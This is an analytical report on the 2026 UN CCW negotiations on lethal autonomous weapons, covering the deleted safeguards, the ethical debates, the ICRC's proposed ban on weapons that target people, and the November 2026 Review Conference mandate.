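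The surviving text also requires that people be able to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, which serves part of the purpose of explainability. A commander can learn that a munition often confuses canvas-covered farm lorries with military ones without knowing why the software does it. That knowledge is usually enough for her to decide where to launch, but it is less useful to the engineer who has to fix the fault.

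The biggest loss from the deletion is traceability. Suppose a munition destroys a farmer's lorry outside its assigned search area. The officer may have entered the wrong coordinates, the software may have extended the search, or an enemy may have interfered with the munition's navigation. Without a log, investigators may be unable to tell which happened. People are still responsible under the accountability paragraphs, but those paragraphs do little to ensure that anyone can identify the person responsible.

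The provision on investigations might have helped, but the Chair shortened it on 3 September. The United Kingdom noticed that the words on investigation, reporting and appropriate action had gone. This left a requirement that states "must" have internal mechanisms for incidents, with no description of what the mechanisms should do. The Chair's summary of the outcome also omits the proposal for operational logs.

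Negotiators can still bring the terms back. Ireland described the elements as non-exhaustive and said that states could introduce missing concepts later. Opponents can reply that the group discussed the terms for years and left them out. Supporters might do better to begin with the sentence on logs. It avoids the disputed terms, requires no disclosure to other states and does not limit how a weapon learns, so most of the objections raised in September would not apply to it.

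## Ethical considerations and the proposed ban on weapons that target people

Negotiators also deleted the reference to ethics from the elements. The December draft had asked states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" as part of the measure on the chain of command. The ethical dispute is over whether a weapon may find and kill a person when nobody has decided to kill that particular person, even if the weapon is predictable and reliable, meaning that it does what its users expect.

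### Dignity and mercy

A munition might search a wood for people carrying rifles and dive on the first person it finds. If he is an enemy soldier and the munition has identified him correctly, the strike may well be lawful. Critics still object that he died because his heat and shape matched a pattern, as a lorry's might have. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made this argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He thought that a human being should decide whether to use lethal force and bear the moral weight of each life lost. If it is inherently wrong for a machine to make that decision, he argued, no level of technical competence can justify letting it do so.

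A machine also cannot decide to spare someone its rules allow it to kill. George Orwell was fighting in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but wrote that he held his fire partly because of the trousers. No rule of war protected the man. A programmer could write a rule for this case, but could not anticipate every sight that might make a soldier hold his fire.

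The loss is real, but its importance is hard to judge. Many soldiers would have fired at the man, and fear or revenge also leads soldiers to kill people they should have spared.

The argument from dignity has a different problem because it seems to rule out weapons that almost everyone accepts. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away sees none of the men he kills and has no chance to spare them. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that whether a weapon has a human operator makes little difference to the dignity of the people under attack.

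Supporters of the ban can reply that a commander who orders artillery fire on a trench has at least decided to kill the men in it, whereas an autonomous munition selects someone nobody had in mind by matching them to a category. This difference is small if the commander shells a whole wood because soldiers are probably in it. The closest comparison is the anti-personnel mine, which kills whoever steps on it. Most states have banned such mines, but mainly because they harm civilians long after a war.

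Concern for human dignity is a weak reason to ban all autonomous weapons, but a better reason to ban those that target people. A munition that homes in on radar may kill the radar's crew, but it does not select which people to attack.

### Who answers for a death

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. The programmers could not have foreseen it, the commander did not control it, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow thought fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, partly out of respect for the enemy.

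The elements assign responsibility to states and individuals, which partly addresses this concern, but an officer who reasonably relied on a well-tested munition may still be blameless.

Even when the munition works, nobody has considered whether the man in the wood should die. The officer can explain why she sent it there, but he in particular died only because he matched the pattern. But an artillery commander could hardly give his family a better answer, so this version of the argument has the same difficulty as the one about dignity.

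### Whether machines might kill fewer civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known ethical case for autonomous weapons. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot has no instinct to save itself, so it can hold fire until a target is confirmed, even if the enemy destroys it first. It does not panic or take revenge. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each intended attack against the rules and blocks any that they forbid.

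Arkin supported this with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. These figures are a good reason not to compare machines with an ideal soldier, but they do not show that a machine would do better. An ethical governor can only apply the rules to the sensor data it receives, so it would approve an attack on a farmer if the software had labelled him a fighter. Arkin did not claim that the technology was ready, and he has supported a moratorium until it can outperform people.

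Russia makes a similar claim with fewer reservations. It told the September preparatory meeting that these weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harmful effects in the context of IHL, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* responds to such claims by saying that promoters of new battlefield technologies often call them more humane and precise, but that civilians have fared no better in today's most technologically sophisticated wars. That is a good reason for scepticism, although commanders' choices about what to attack may explain much of the harm in those wars.

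If Arkin turned out to be right about some weapon, the two ethical positions would conflict, because Heyns's principle would rule out the weapon even if it spared hundreds of civilians. Many people would find that hard to defend to those civilians, and the principle seems a bad basis for a rule unless practical reasons also support the rule.

### The Martens clause

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed, as a compromise, that where the treaty had no rule, people would still be protected by principles that come from established custom, the laws of humanity and the public conscience.

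The CCW's preamble contains a modern version of this clause, and the December draft of the GGE on LAWS repeated it as a separate paragraph. Human Rights Watch does not list that paragraph among the deletions, so it probably remains in the elements. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan said on 1 September that the rules on targeting do not cover every question, and gave the clause as an example.

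Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. The narrower reading is only that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it, since customary law still applies. On a stronger reading, the principles of humanity and the public conscience can themselves make a weapon unlawful. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of addressing rapid changes in military technology, but it did not conclude that nuclear weapons are unlawful in all circumstances. The clause is therefore unlikely to prohibit loitering munitions, which are far less destructive.

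The public conscience is also hard to measure. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries for the Stop Killer Robots campaign in late 2020, about six in ten people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans' opposition weakened when they heard that the weapons could protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. Governments can fairly cite such surveys as a reason to negotiate a ban, but the surveys are poor evidence that the law already bans these weapons.

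### How the reference to ethics disappeared

The 2019 guiding principles open with a statement that international law "as well as relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work. None of the eleven principles that follow mentions ethics. The group's 2021 mandate repeated the statement, but its 2023 mandate did not.

In den Bosch's rolling text still referred to ethics but gave it less weight than law. When he presented the December version to observers in January 2026, he said he had been "detangling legal and ethical obligations", according to Acheson. In that version, a responsible chain of command included a human assessment of legal obligations, but only "due regard" for ethical considerations.

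The wording may have changed slightly by 1 September, when Israel's delegate referred to an "assessment of legal and ethical considerations". According to the United Nations transcript, he said that combining this with the chain of command was confusing and mixed too many concepts, and he wanted to keep only the first sentence. China asked the Chair to delete everything after "in particular". In the December version, that deletion would also have removed the ethics phrase. China said that countries understand "responsible" differently, that legal obligations are internal affairs, and that there cannot be a uniform standard. Cameroon wanted states to take ethical risks into account.

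Neither Israel nor China argued that ethics was irrelevant. In den Bosch could have met Israel's objection by giving ethics its own subparagraph. China's reasoning was about responsibility and legal obligations, but it applies at least as well to ethics, since governments disagree more about the morality of war than about its law. That reasoning would be a good objection to letting one state judge another by its own morals, but it is weaker against a recommendation that each state consider ethics. The phrase did not specify whose ethics, so each state could have used its own.

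On 3 September, Portugal's delegate said that the ethical and legal framework for military AI was lacking or not clear enough, according to the United Nations transcript. The report that the group adopted no longer included the reference to ethics. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Panama's delegate expressed regret, saying that the need for consensus had left the report with "some very important gaps" and naming ethical considerations among the missing elements, according to the United Nations transcript.

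### What "due regard" could have done

The deleted words had no legal force because they were part of a recommendation in a non-binding text, but they could have had some in a treaty. In 2015, an arbitral tribunal interpreted a duty of "due regard" in the law of the sea, in a dispute between Mauritius and the United Kingdom over the Chagos Islands. It held that Britain did not have to avoid every impairment of Mauritius's rights, but could not simply note those rights and do as it wished. A similar duty about ethics would oblige a state to show that someone had seriously considered the ethical problems of an attack, without requiring any particular conclusion.

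In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes a case where a duty to consider ethics might matter. He was on patrol in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked a slow loop around his team with some goats, and the soldiers realised she was reporting their position by radio. Scharre believes the law would have allowed them to shoot her because she was taking part in the fighting, though some lawyers would disagree. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her. An officer with such a duty would have a reason to ask whether some enemy lookouts might be children before sending a munition to hunt them.

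Governments might reasonably worry that critics would use such a duty to condemn a commander for a lawful attack, though a commander who had considered the problem and recorded her reasons would be hard to fault. The phrase would probably have helped diplomats more than courts. Diplomats could have cited it as proof that every party accepted ethics as a reason to restrict these weapons, and then proposed a specific restriction.

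### The ICRC's paragraph 35 bis

The restriction with the most ethical support is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed adding this ban to the July draft as paragraph 35 bis. The paragraph would prohibit states in all circumstances from developing and using LAWS that are designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover weapons whose target profile (the set of sensor readings that makes a weapon attack) otherwise represents a person.

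The ICRC's wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. That definition depends on what a mine is designed to do, but the ICRC's wording also covers how people use a weapon. An army therefore could not evade the ban by buying a munition designed to find lorries and reprogramming it to find people.

The ban would still allow many autonomous weapons. The ICRC says it does not want to ban them all. States could still use munitions that target radars or tanks, even though the strikes would kill crews. An automatic gun on a border could not fire at an intruder by itself, but it could still detect the intruder and alert a soldier, who would decide whether to fire.

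The proposal has a gap that its supporters should want to close. It applies only to LAWS, and paragraph 25 excludes a system from that category when personnel have determined the specific target or group of targets. If an officer gives a drone a photograph of an enemy commander and the drone finds him by matching his face to it, she has chosen the target, so the drone is probably not a LAWS and paragraph 35 bis would not prohibit it. The same is true if she assigns a munition to a particular patrol that she has seen. In both cases, a person has decided whom to kill, which answers part of the argument from dignity, but either weapon might fail to detect that its target was trying to surrender.

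### Surrender, police and armed groups

Surrender is central to the ICRC's legal case. IHL forbids attacks on soldiers who have clearly shown that they intend to surrender or who are too badly wounded to fight, provided that they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. It also forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking these rules or harming civilians.

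A soldier can gain the law's protection in a second by surrendering or being disabled by a wound, whereas a tank usually remains a military objective until someone captures or destroys it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Failaka Island waved white cloths at an American reconnaissance drone because they knew that naval gunfire usually followed it. Sailors watching the video understood that the soldiers were surrendering. Developers could train software to recognise a white flag or raised hands, but soldiers also surrender by dropping a rifle or shouting, and a wounded man lying still may look much like a sniper.

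Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) supports the ban on grounds of dignity and algorithmic bias. Such bias is well documented in civilian software. In 2019 the American standards institute NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others. The best algorithms had much smaller gaps, so bias of this size is not inevitable. A weapon would also look for a body or a rifle more often than a face, but it could make comparable errors with people who carry farm tools or use crutches.

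The ICRC is also concerned about police use, which the CCW does not cover. Paragraph 35 bis might still help, because police forces tend to buy equipment that manufacturers first developed for armies.

The concern about armed groups and criminals is justified, but the ban would probably do less to address it. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and software that detects people in camera images is now free to download. A ban would keep purpose-built weapons out of state arsenals, from which others might steal or copy them, but it could not stop a competent programmer from building a crude autonomous weapon.

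### Why the July draft had no ban

The idea was familiar long before July. According to Acheson, several participants in the Chair's January consultation with observers asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people. At the time, In den Bosch was urging delegations to look for compromises rather than suggest new ideas.

A ban on weapons that target people was a poor fit for the draft. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the draft's first five paragraphs of prohibitions and regulations largely repeated existing law. That law forbids attacks on civilians and surrendering soldiers, but it has no general rule against letting a machine select an enemy soldier who is still fighting, so the ban would have been new law. Russia opposes additional prohibitions, and Israel told the group on 1 September that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient, according to the United Nations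 transcript. Either state could have blocked a report that contained the ban.

Supporters of a treaty had also decided not to insist on the ban. The 76 states that were ready to negotiate from the rolling text had accepted a starting point without it, and the ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations despite the omission.

The Holy See, which is a party to the convention, was one of the few delegations to ask for the ban during the final session, mainly on ethical grounds. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that a machine can make a technical choice between options, but only human beings can truly decide, and that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned that political and military leaders were avoiding responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines.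 The Holy See nevertheless joined the consensus in September on a report that mentioned neither ethics nor the ban.

Panama also told the group on 1 September that states should stop a "dangerous moral red line" from being crossed, a warning it attributed to the president of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General. In den Bosch already expected states to miss the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty.

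### The military case for targeting people

An army that accepted the ban would give up autonomous attacks on enemy fighters, who are its most common targets. Infantry often advance on foot or on motorcycles, and many armed groups have few vehicles that a munition could recognise as military. Where jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots, autonomous drones may be the only kind that can still stop an assault. Losing them would most harm a small army facing a much larger one, because it has fewer soldiers to hold a front.

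Several European states have left the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia, as Le Poidevin noted in a Reuters report. They had accepted a ban on weapons that people set off by their presence, but then decided they might need them against an invading army. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, if modelled on the same definition, would face the same pressure.

A ban could also lead commanders to use something worse. If an officer is forbidden to send an autonomous munition to find soldiers in a wood, she might shell the wood instead, which is lawful if she expects little civilian harm. A villager gathering firewood there might have been safer with the munition. This applies Arkin's argument to a particular attack. It is persuasive if the munition can distinguish a soldier from a villager, but otherwise the officer should not use the munition either.

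The ICRC's case for a ban is stronger in towns and villages, where fighters and civilians mix and soldiers may surrender at close range, than on an empty stretch of front line. Negotiators who could not get a complete ban might therefore consider an exception for closed areas, modelled on the CCW's amended protocol on mines. The protocol allows armies to use certain anti-personnel mines only in marked areas that soldiers monitor, with a fence or similar barrier to keep civilians out. A similar rule would allow an automatic gun to defend a fenced strip of border but prohibit a munition that searches a village for people to attack. It would protect most civilians, but states would still have to work out how an enemy soldier inside the fence could surrender to the gun.

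## The closed negotiation on the last day

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, In den Bosch sent delegations a revised report that still recommended that weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable. By the early hours of Saturday the parties had adopted a text without those words. Most of the bargaining in between took place in a room without cameras or observers. The evidence about it consists of delegations' public statements just before and after, and what a few unnamed people told reporters.

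### A draft that most delegations could accept

The United Nations (2026) transcripts of Thursday morning and afternoon record 38 states' first impressions of the draft. About a dozen were ready to accept it as it stood, or at least to live with it. Germany's ambassador said "nothing" kept his delegation from joining consensus, although he regretted the loss of the paragraph on manufacture and transfer.

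Others warned against further cuts. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and said agreement would be hard to reach if anyone weakened the text. Brazil thought further dilution would be untenable, and Belgium said the text could only be strengthened from there.

Russia and the United States, which later got most of the blame, both sounded fairly satisfied. Russia called the draft another step in the right direction, with a number of points still to fine-tune. The United States took up three tests that Switzerland had proposed: whether the text was legally sound, whether it combined prohibitions with regulations, and whether it was a good enough basis for further work. It thought the draft already did well on the last two. In den Bosch told delegates that this was "almost consensus", but advised them to reconsider any plans for Friday night.

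### Thirteen disputed paragraphs

The group then read the elements paragraph by paragraph. In den Bosch had left the characterization for later and the four paragraphs on human control for the evening. Delegations accepted five of the other 18 paragraphs without comment and disputed 13. Russia proposed changes to ten of the 13, and the United States to about as many, though some of these were small, such as an American request to replace "which" with "that".

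When a dispute dragged on, In den Bosch "parked" the paragraph and moved to the next. He had little choice with so many speakers, but this left most of the text for the last day.

In paragraph 31, Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", and said the change was only stylistic. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru objected. India sympathised with Russia but was flexible. In den Bosch stopped the discussion because he feared 41 statements on the same point. By the next afternoon the paragraph apparently used "must".

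Russia also asked to delete paragraph 47, on design and development, as redundant. Brazil replied that design is the most critical phase for making sure that a weapon complies later, and Pakistan said that delegations could accept some redundancy. The United States said it could not accept the provision on legal reviews of modified weapons, and Russia wanted to delete what was probably the same provision. Both paragraph 47 and the provision on legal reviews were dropped.

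Russia and the United States did not always agree. Russia wanted to restate in paragraph 27 that IHL applies regardless of the technology used, and the United States objected. The Russian delegate said he had never heard this objection. The American delegate said his government had raised it whenever the subject came up. Russia then suggested that the two delegations might settle the matter informally.

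### From Thursday evening to Saturday morning

Informal talks on the human control paragraphs began at seven that evening in Room 3, and no public record of them exists. Stop Killer Robots had put its comments on record in the afternoon because it would not be present.

On Friday the outcome was still in doubt. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) cited diplomatic sources who said the US and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a text that most countries supported. One source feared that the group would run out of time, drop provisions it had discussed for years and still fail to agree.

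The group held one short formal session that afternoon. In den Bosch put his reading of the characterization on record, and Türkiye delivered its adoption statement early because it would be unable to do so at the adoption itself. In den Bosch then stopped the clock and told delegations to return to Room 3 at 7.30 pm to finish and adopt the report. The United Nations has since cut the audio of this session from three hours and 14 minutes to nine minutes. The transcript, made from the longer version, contains little besides these two statements, so the missing part was probably a long wait.

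The Washington Post reported that negotiators spent nearly 15 hours on the text on Friday. If they started at ten in the morning, a usual time for UN meetings, they would have finished at about one on Saturday. That is consistent with Human Rights Watch's account that the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September. The clock had been officially stopped, so the report is dated Friday. The public part of the meeting on Friday afternoon interrupted the closed negotiation.

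### What went, and when

Negotiators probably cut the limit on changing a weapon's mission parameters on the last night, after the formal session. Türkiye had referred to the limit, in paragraph 36(d), that afternoon. The following week, at the meeting to prepare the November conference, Norway said that the requirement for a person to authorise such changes had not reached the final text, according to the United Nations transcript. France also listed limits on these changes among the missing elements.

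The ban on using LAWS when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited, previously paragraph 32, seems to have been removed too. Türkiye mentioned a paragraph 32 worded with "must", but this was probably the old paragraph 33, because the numbering had changed by then. Legal reviews had moved from paragraph 38 to 37 and mission parameters from 37(d) to 36(d), so an earlier paragraph had been removed.

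Brazil said the following week that the final version failed to recognise the prohibition of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. The ICRC said that a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been dropped. This is a bigger loss than most of those reported in the press, since the ICRC had singled out the paragraph in August. The existing rule against indiscriminate attacks still applies, but the elements apparently no longer state how it applies to a weapon that selects its own target.

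The table includes what In den Bosch had already taken out on Thursday:

| Deletion | When | Who reported the loss | Who had objected in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and transfer | 3 September draft | The Chair | Unnamed delegations, over the verb |
| Explainability | 3 September draft | Human Rights Watch, Chile | China, Israel, India |
| International law beyond armed conflict | 3 September draft | Human Rights Watch | Türkiye |
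| Ban on use when effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Probably by Friday afternoon | Brazil, ICRC | United States, Israel |
| Reliability, predictability, traceability | After the 3 September draft | Human Rights Watch, Brazil, Norway | United States, Israel; China in part |
| Ethical considerations | By the adopted report | Human Rights Watch, Ireland, Panama | Israel and China, to the wording around it |
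| Human review of targets | After the 3 September draft | The Washington Post | Probably Israel and China |
| Legal reviews after modification | After the 3 September draft | Ireland, France | United States, Russia |
| Design and development | After the 3 September draft | Human Rights Watch | Russia |
| Limits on changing mission parameters | Probably the last night | Norway, France | United States and Türkiye, in part |

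### The Washington Post's account

The Post's article of 26 September, based on documents and three unnamed people, gives the most detailed account of the last day. According to IANS's summary, American and Russian diplomats removed the safeguards after the UN switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts.

Summaries differ on what the Post compared the number of lawyers with. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, in Russian, says the teams had nearly twice as many lawyers as other countries. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), in Chinese, compares the ten lawyers with the number of diplomats in other delegations. Both say amendments came too fast for small delegations to follow. One of the Post's sources called it death by a thousand paper cuts.

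The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper, and neither government seems to have answered the account since.

Much of the story fits the public record. The United States had asked on Thursday to delete the provision on predictability and reliability, and Russia had asked to delete the one on design. Stop Killer Robots knew by Thursday afternoon that it would not attend the informal talks, so the exclusion of observers was no surprise, at least that evening. Austria, whose delegates took part, complained openly about last-minute changes by "a few delegations", which it did not name.

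The claims about how many lawyers there were, how fast the amendments came and who proposed each cut on Friday come from unnamed sources. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes, but campaigners could not watch the closed talks, so its account must depend on delegates or on comparing the drafts. Diplomats who spoke to Reuters blamed the same two governments before the talks ended, which supports these accounts, although some of them may also have spoken to the Post.

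The United States and Russia may well have led the cutting on Friday, but the Post's account, at least as other outlets summarised it, probably gives them too much of the responsibility. Israel and China had also objected to several of the deleted provisions, and they, rather than the United States or Russia, made the recorded objections to the wording around ethics.

### Why the objectors prevailed

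Under consensus, one state can keep a paragraph out of the report, even if thirty others support it, by threatening to block the whole report. For this to work, the state must be willing to go without a report, or at least seem willing.

To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a supporter of strong rules gives the Thursday draft seven out of ten, the adopted text four and no text zero. An objector gives the Thursday draft two, the adopted text five and no text four. The objector prefers no text to the Thursday draft, so it can credibly threaten to block that draft. The supporter prefers the adopted text to no text, so it accepts it. Both end up better off than with no text, but the objector gets most of what it wanted.

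Supporters had good reasons to fear ending without a report. The talks had used all thirty days of their mandate, and the meeting to prepare the November conference began the following week. In den Bosch could let the talks run past the deadline for a night but could not add another session. Without a report, the states that wanted negotiations would have had no agreed text to start from, only a chair's draft that several governments rejected.

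Supporters of restrictions had already lost several years to the same bargaining. In 2018 experts agreed on ten possible principles before dawn on a Saturday, and a campaigner blamed countries including the United States and Russia for blocking consensus, according to Fox Business' *group us russia block consensus at killer robots meeting*. The 2021 talks produced no substantive agreement. Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* quotes a campaigner who said the outcome did not reflect the will of the vast majority of states. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible.

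The public warnings on Thursday did not change this. Switzerland had said that further deletions could endanger the whole package. A week later it regretted losing elements it considered central, but called the adoption a positive development. Several delegations had also said on Thursday that they could improve the text in later negotiations. That is a sensible way to treat a set of elements, but it showed objectors that supporters would probably accept a weaker set.

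The objectors could not insist on everything they wanted, because a collapse of the talks would have given willing states a stronger case for writing a treaty elsewhere. Russia and India both said they did not want that. Le Poidevin's sources said the United States had formally approached at least six governments for support on the draft. One of them took this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus. The United States also accepted a requirement of control, after refusing "human control" in March, and China did not block a description of the weapons that was wider than it had wanted.

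Differences in legal staff between delegations probably mattered less than the consensus rule. A small delegation that has heard the arguments for weeks can notice without a team of lawyers that a paragraph on predictability has disappeared. Lawyers help more when text is reworded. If someone changes a verb in six paragraphs late at night, a delegate without a lawyer may not see the combined effect, and may be unable to reach anyone at home who does. She can then either block a report that most of her allies want or let it pass.

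### How governments described the result

In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result" when he presented it the following week, and said every delegation felt it had made difficult concessions. Germany said the report looked excellent after a few nights' rest, and that substantive consensus had become rare in Geneva. Cuba said the text had been weakened but was a sufficient foundation for future work. Mexico would have liked firmer provisions on preventing bias and better guarantees of predictability.

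The United States welcomed the agreed description of the weapons but said the group had run out of time to settle how existing rules apply and when to review modified systems. Norway also said that some measures were not ready in time. That is true of a few measures, but a lack of time does not explain why negotiators deleted a provision on reliability that had been in the draft the day before. Austria's complaint about late changes fits that deletion better.

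The ICRC objected that the report recalls general principles of IHL instead of giving practical guidance to the people who develop and use the weapons. It called this a missed opportunity but "far from a dead end".

Critics of the text nevertheless had a reason to call it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil, Ireland and Human Rights Watch all wanted negotiations to start in November, and they could hardly argue for that while calling the text worthless. Their praise is therefore better evidence that they wanted to negotiate than that the text was good.

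### Legal accuracy, military freedom or the price of agreement

Some American edits fit the explanation that what remained was the technical work of stating the law correctly. The delegation asked to limit one paragraph to violations of a state's own obligations, since an American court could not punish someone for breaking a treaty the United States had never joined. It also wanted "need to" instead of "must" in a paragraph it did not regard as existing law.

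Legal accuracy explains the other cuts much less well. The provision on reliability was only a recommendation, and in another paragraph Russia wanted to weaken even "should" to "are encouraged to". If the paragraph on design was only redundant, as Russia said, deleting it did not correct a legal error.

A wish to protect military freedom explains the pattern better. General statements of law mostly survived, while measures that would affect how states build, modify and program weapons tended to be deleted. The Pentagon was also rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons. According to 凤凰网's summary of the Post, Trump's order in June allowed 90 days for this, so the deadline fell close to the talks. The Post noted that several provisions of the existing directive resemble those deleted in Geneva. A government that may soon change its rules has a reason not to endorse the old ones in a UN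 text, even a non-binding one.

This evidence is indirect. RTVI reports that Trump told the UN on 22 September that his country rejects any globalist scheme to control AI, but he was speaking about AI in general and more than two weeks after the talks. The East Asia Institute, a South Korean research body cited by 凤凰网, attributes the deletions to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight and Russia's distrust of Western-led rules. That explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's interpretation of their motives and leaves out the other objectors.

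Singapore gave the best reason for making concessions to keep these governments involved, telling the preparatory meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states with significant capabilities. This helps explain why supporters accepted the cuts, whatever the objectors' motives were. But their concessions did not commit the major powers to anything further, and Russia told the same meeting that its position was unchanged.

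## The November 2026 Review Conference and the mandate to 2028

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on the 21st, a few hours after its scheduled close. The parties had to decide what to do next with the September elements. Seven of them wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the parties instead agreed that the GGE would spend two years writing an instrument and would recommend whether it should be legally binding.

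### The proposal for treaty negotiations

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict LAWS. According to Khaama Press, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

All seven sponsors were also among the 44 states that signed the joint statement on moving towards negotiations, which the UN (2025) published as a working paper. France, Germany, Norway and Switzerland had signed it too, but did not sponsor the November proposal. This is weak evidence that they had changed their minds, because Switzerland was providing the conference's president and Norway had recently been linked to the push for negotiations. The Kenyan news site Citizen Digital reported that in September the campaign funder Lex International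 had named Norway among the three governments leading the effort to start them.

Governments also disagreed about how quickly to negotiate. The ICRC wanted states to negotiate a treaty in 2027. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, the United States proposed spreading any negotiations over five years. Its delegation had said in September that the group would almost certainly need several years, with more sessions a year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. More sessions were a sensible request because the group had just run out of time, and they should help states finish sooner. A five-year schedule would still have left states without new rules until about 2031.

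### What governments had asked for

Many governments took positions between supporting and opposing a treaty at the September preparatory meeting, which the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records in an automatic transcript. Press reports tend instead to divide governments into a majority that wants a treaty and a few military powers that do not.

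| Government | Mandate it wanted | On a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol | In favour |
| Panama | Negotiations on a protocol | In favour |
| Switzerland | Negotiations | In favour, possibly with political commitments alongside |
| South Africa | A clear negotiating mandate within the CCW | Did not say |
| France | Negotiations, but ready to accept another mandate | Did not say |
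| Italy | An agreed approach that builds on the elements | Did not say |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support | Did not say |
| Japan | Further discussion towards rules that can command consensus | Did not say |
| South Korea | Further discussion that includes all major states | Did not say |
| China | Any mandate acceptable to all | Did not say |
| India | Enough time for further deliberation | Did not say |
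| United States | Several years of more detailed expert work | Did not say; opposed it in November |
| Russia | A group that remains a forum for discussion | Saw no case for new restrictions |

When China's delegate spoke of "negotiations", he meant negotiations about the mandate, not about a treaty. China then abstained when a General Assembly committee voted on the subject in October. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde called China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The ambiguity does China little harm while Russia and the United States are objecting.

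Germany's clearest commitment is its signature on the joint statement, which supports negotiations based on the rolling text. The United Kingdom has not signed the statement, and in September it asked for neither negotiations nor a treaty. Its position was closer to Japan's than to Germany's.

During the conference, France tried to win support for an instrument with some binding and some non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics. This compromise could work, but that depends largely on which provisions are binding. Reluctant governments would find it easiest to make the prohibitions binding, because those mostly restate existing law, and to leave the more useful practical measures on time limits, testing and training voluntary. The treaty would then add little to states' obligations.

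### Russia's objection to observers

Russia had signalled the procedural dispute two months earlier, at the opening of the preparatory meeting. Its delegate complained that observers, such as campaign groups and regional organisations, had used CCW meetings to make political accusations against parties. According to the UN transcript, he accepted the rules of procedure for the preparatory meeting only, on the condition that observers speak only on subjects in which they specialise and accuse no state. He urged the parties, which had been arguing about the same rules since 2023, to find a lasting solution before November. He said that European Union countries in particular had not welcomed a compromise proposed by the chair of another CCW meeting.

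No solution was ready when the conference opened. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, and the parties could not adopt an agenda. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, stopped the meeting before noon and began informal consultations. The Straits Times reported that he was still seeking a solution six hours later. States continued talks informally, and diplomats said that the dispute forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). On Thursday, Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, some in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

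Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia probably did want to avoid criticism, because its delegate had said so in September. But the dispute began years earlier and also affects the CCW's meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war, so autonomous weapons may not have been the main reason.

Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, was disappointed that the dispute had also prevented the conference from reviewing how states implement the convention, at a time of growing conflicts and civilian casualties.

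### The words of the mandate

By mid-afternoon on Friday the parties still had no agreement, and Head Topics reported in its headline that the talks had collapsed. Delegates continued past four in the morning and settled on a text. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International and supports a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

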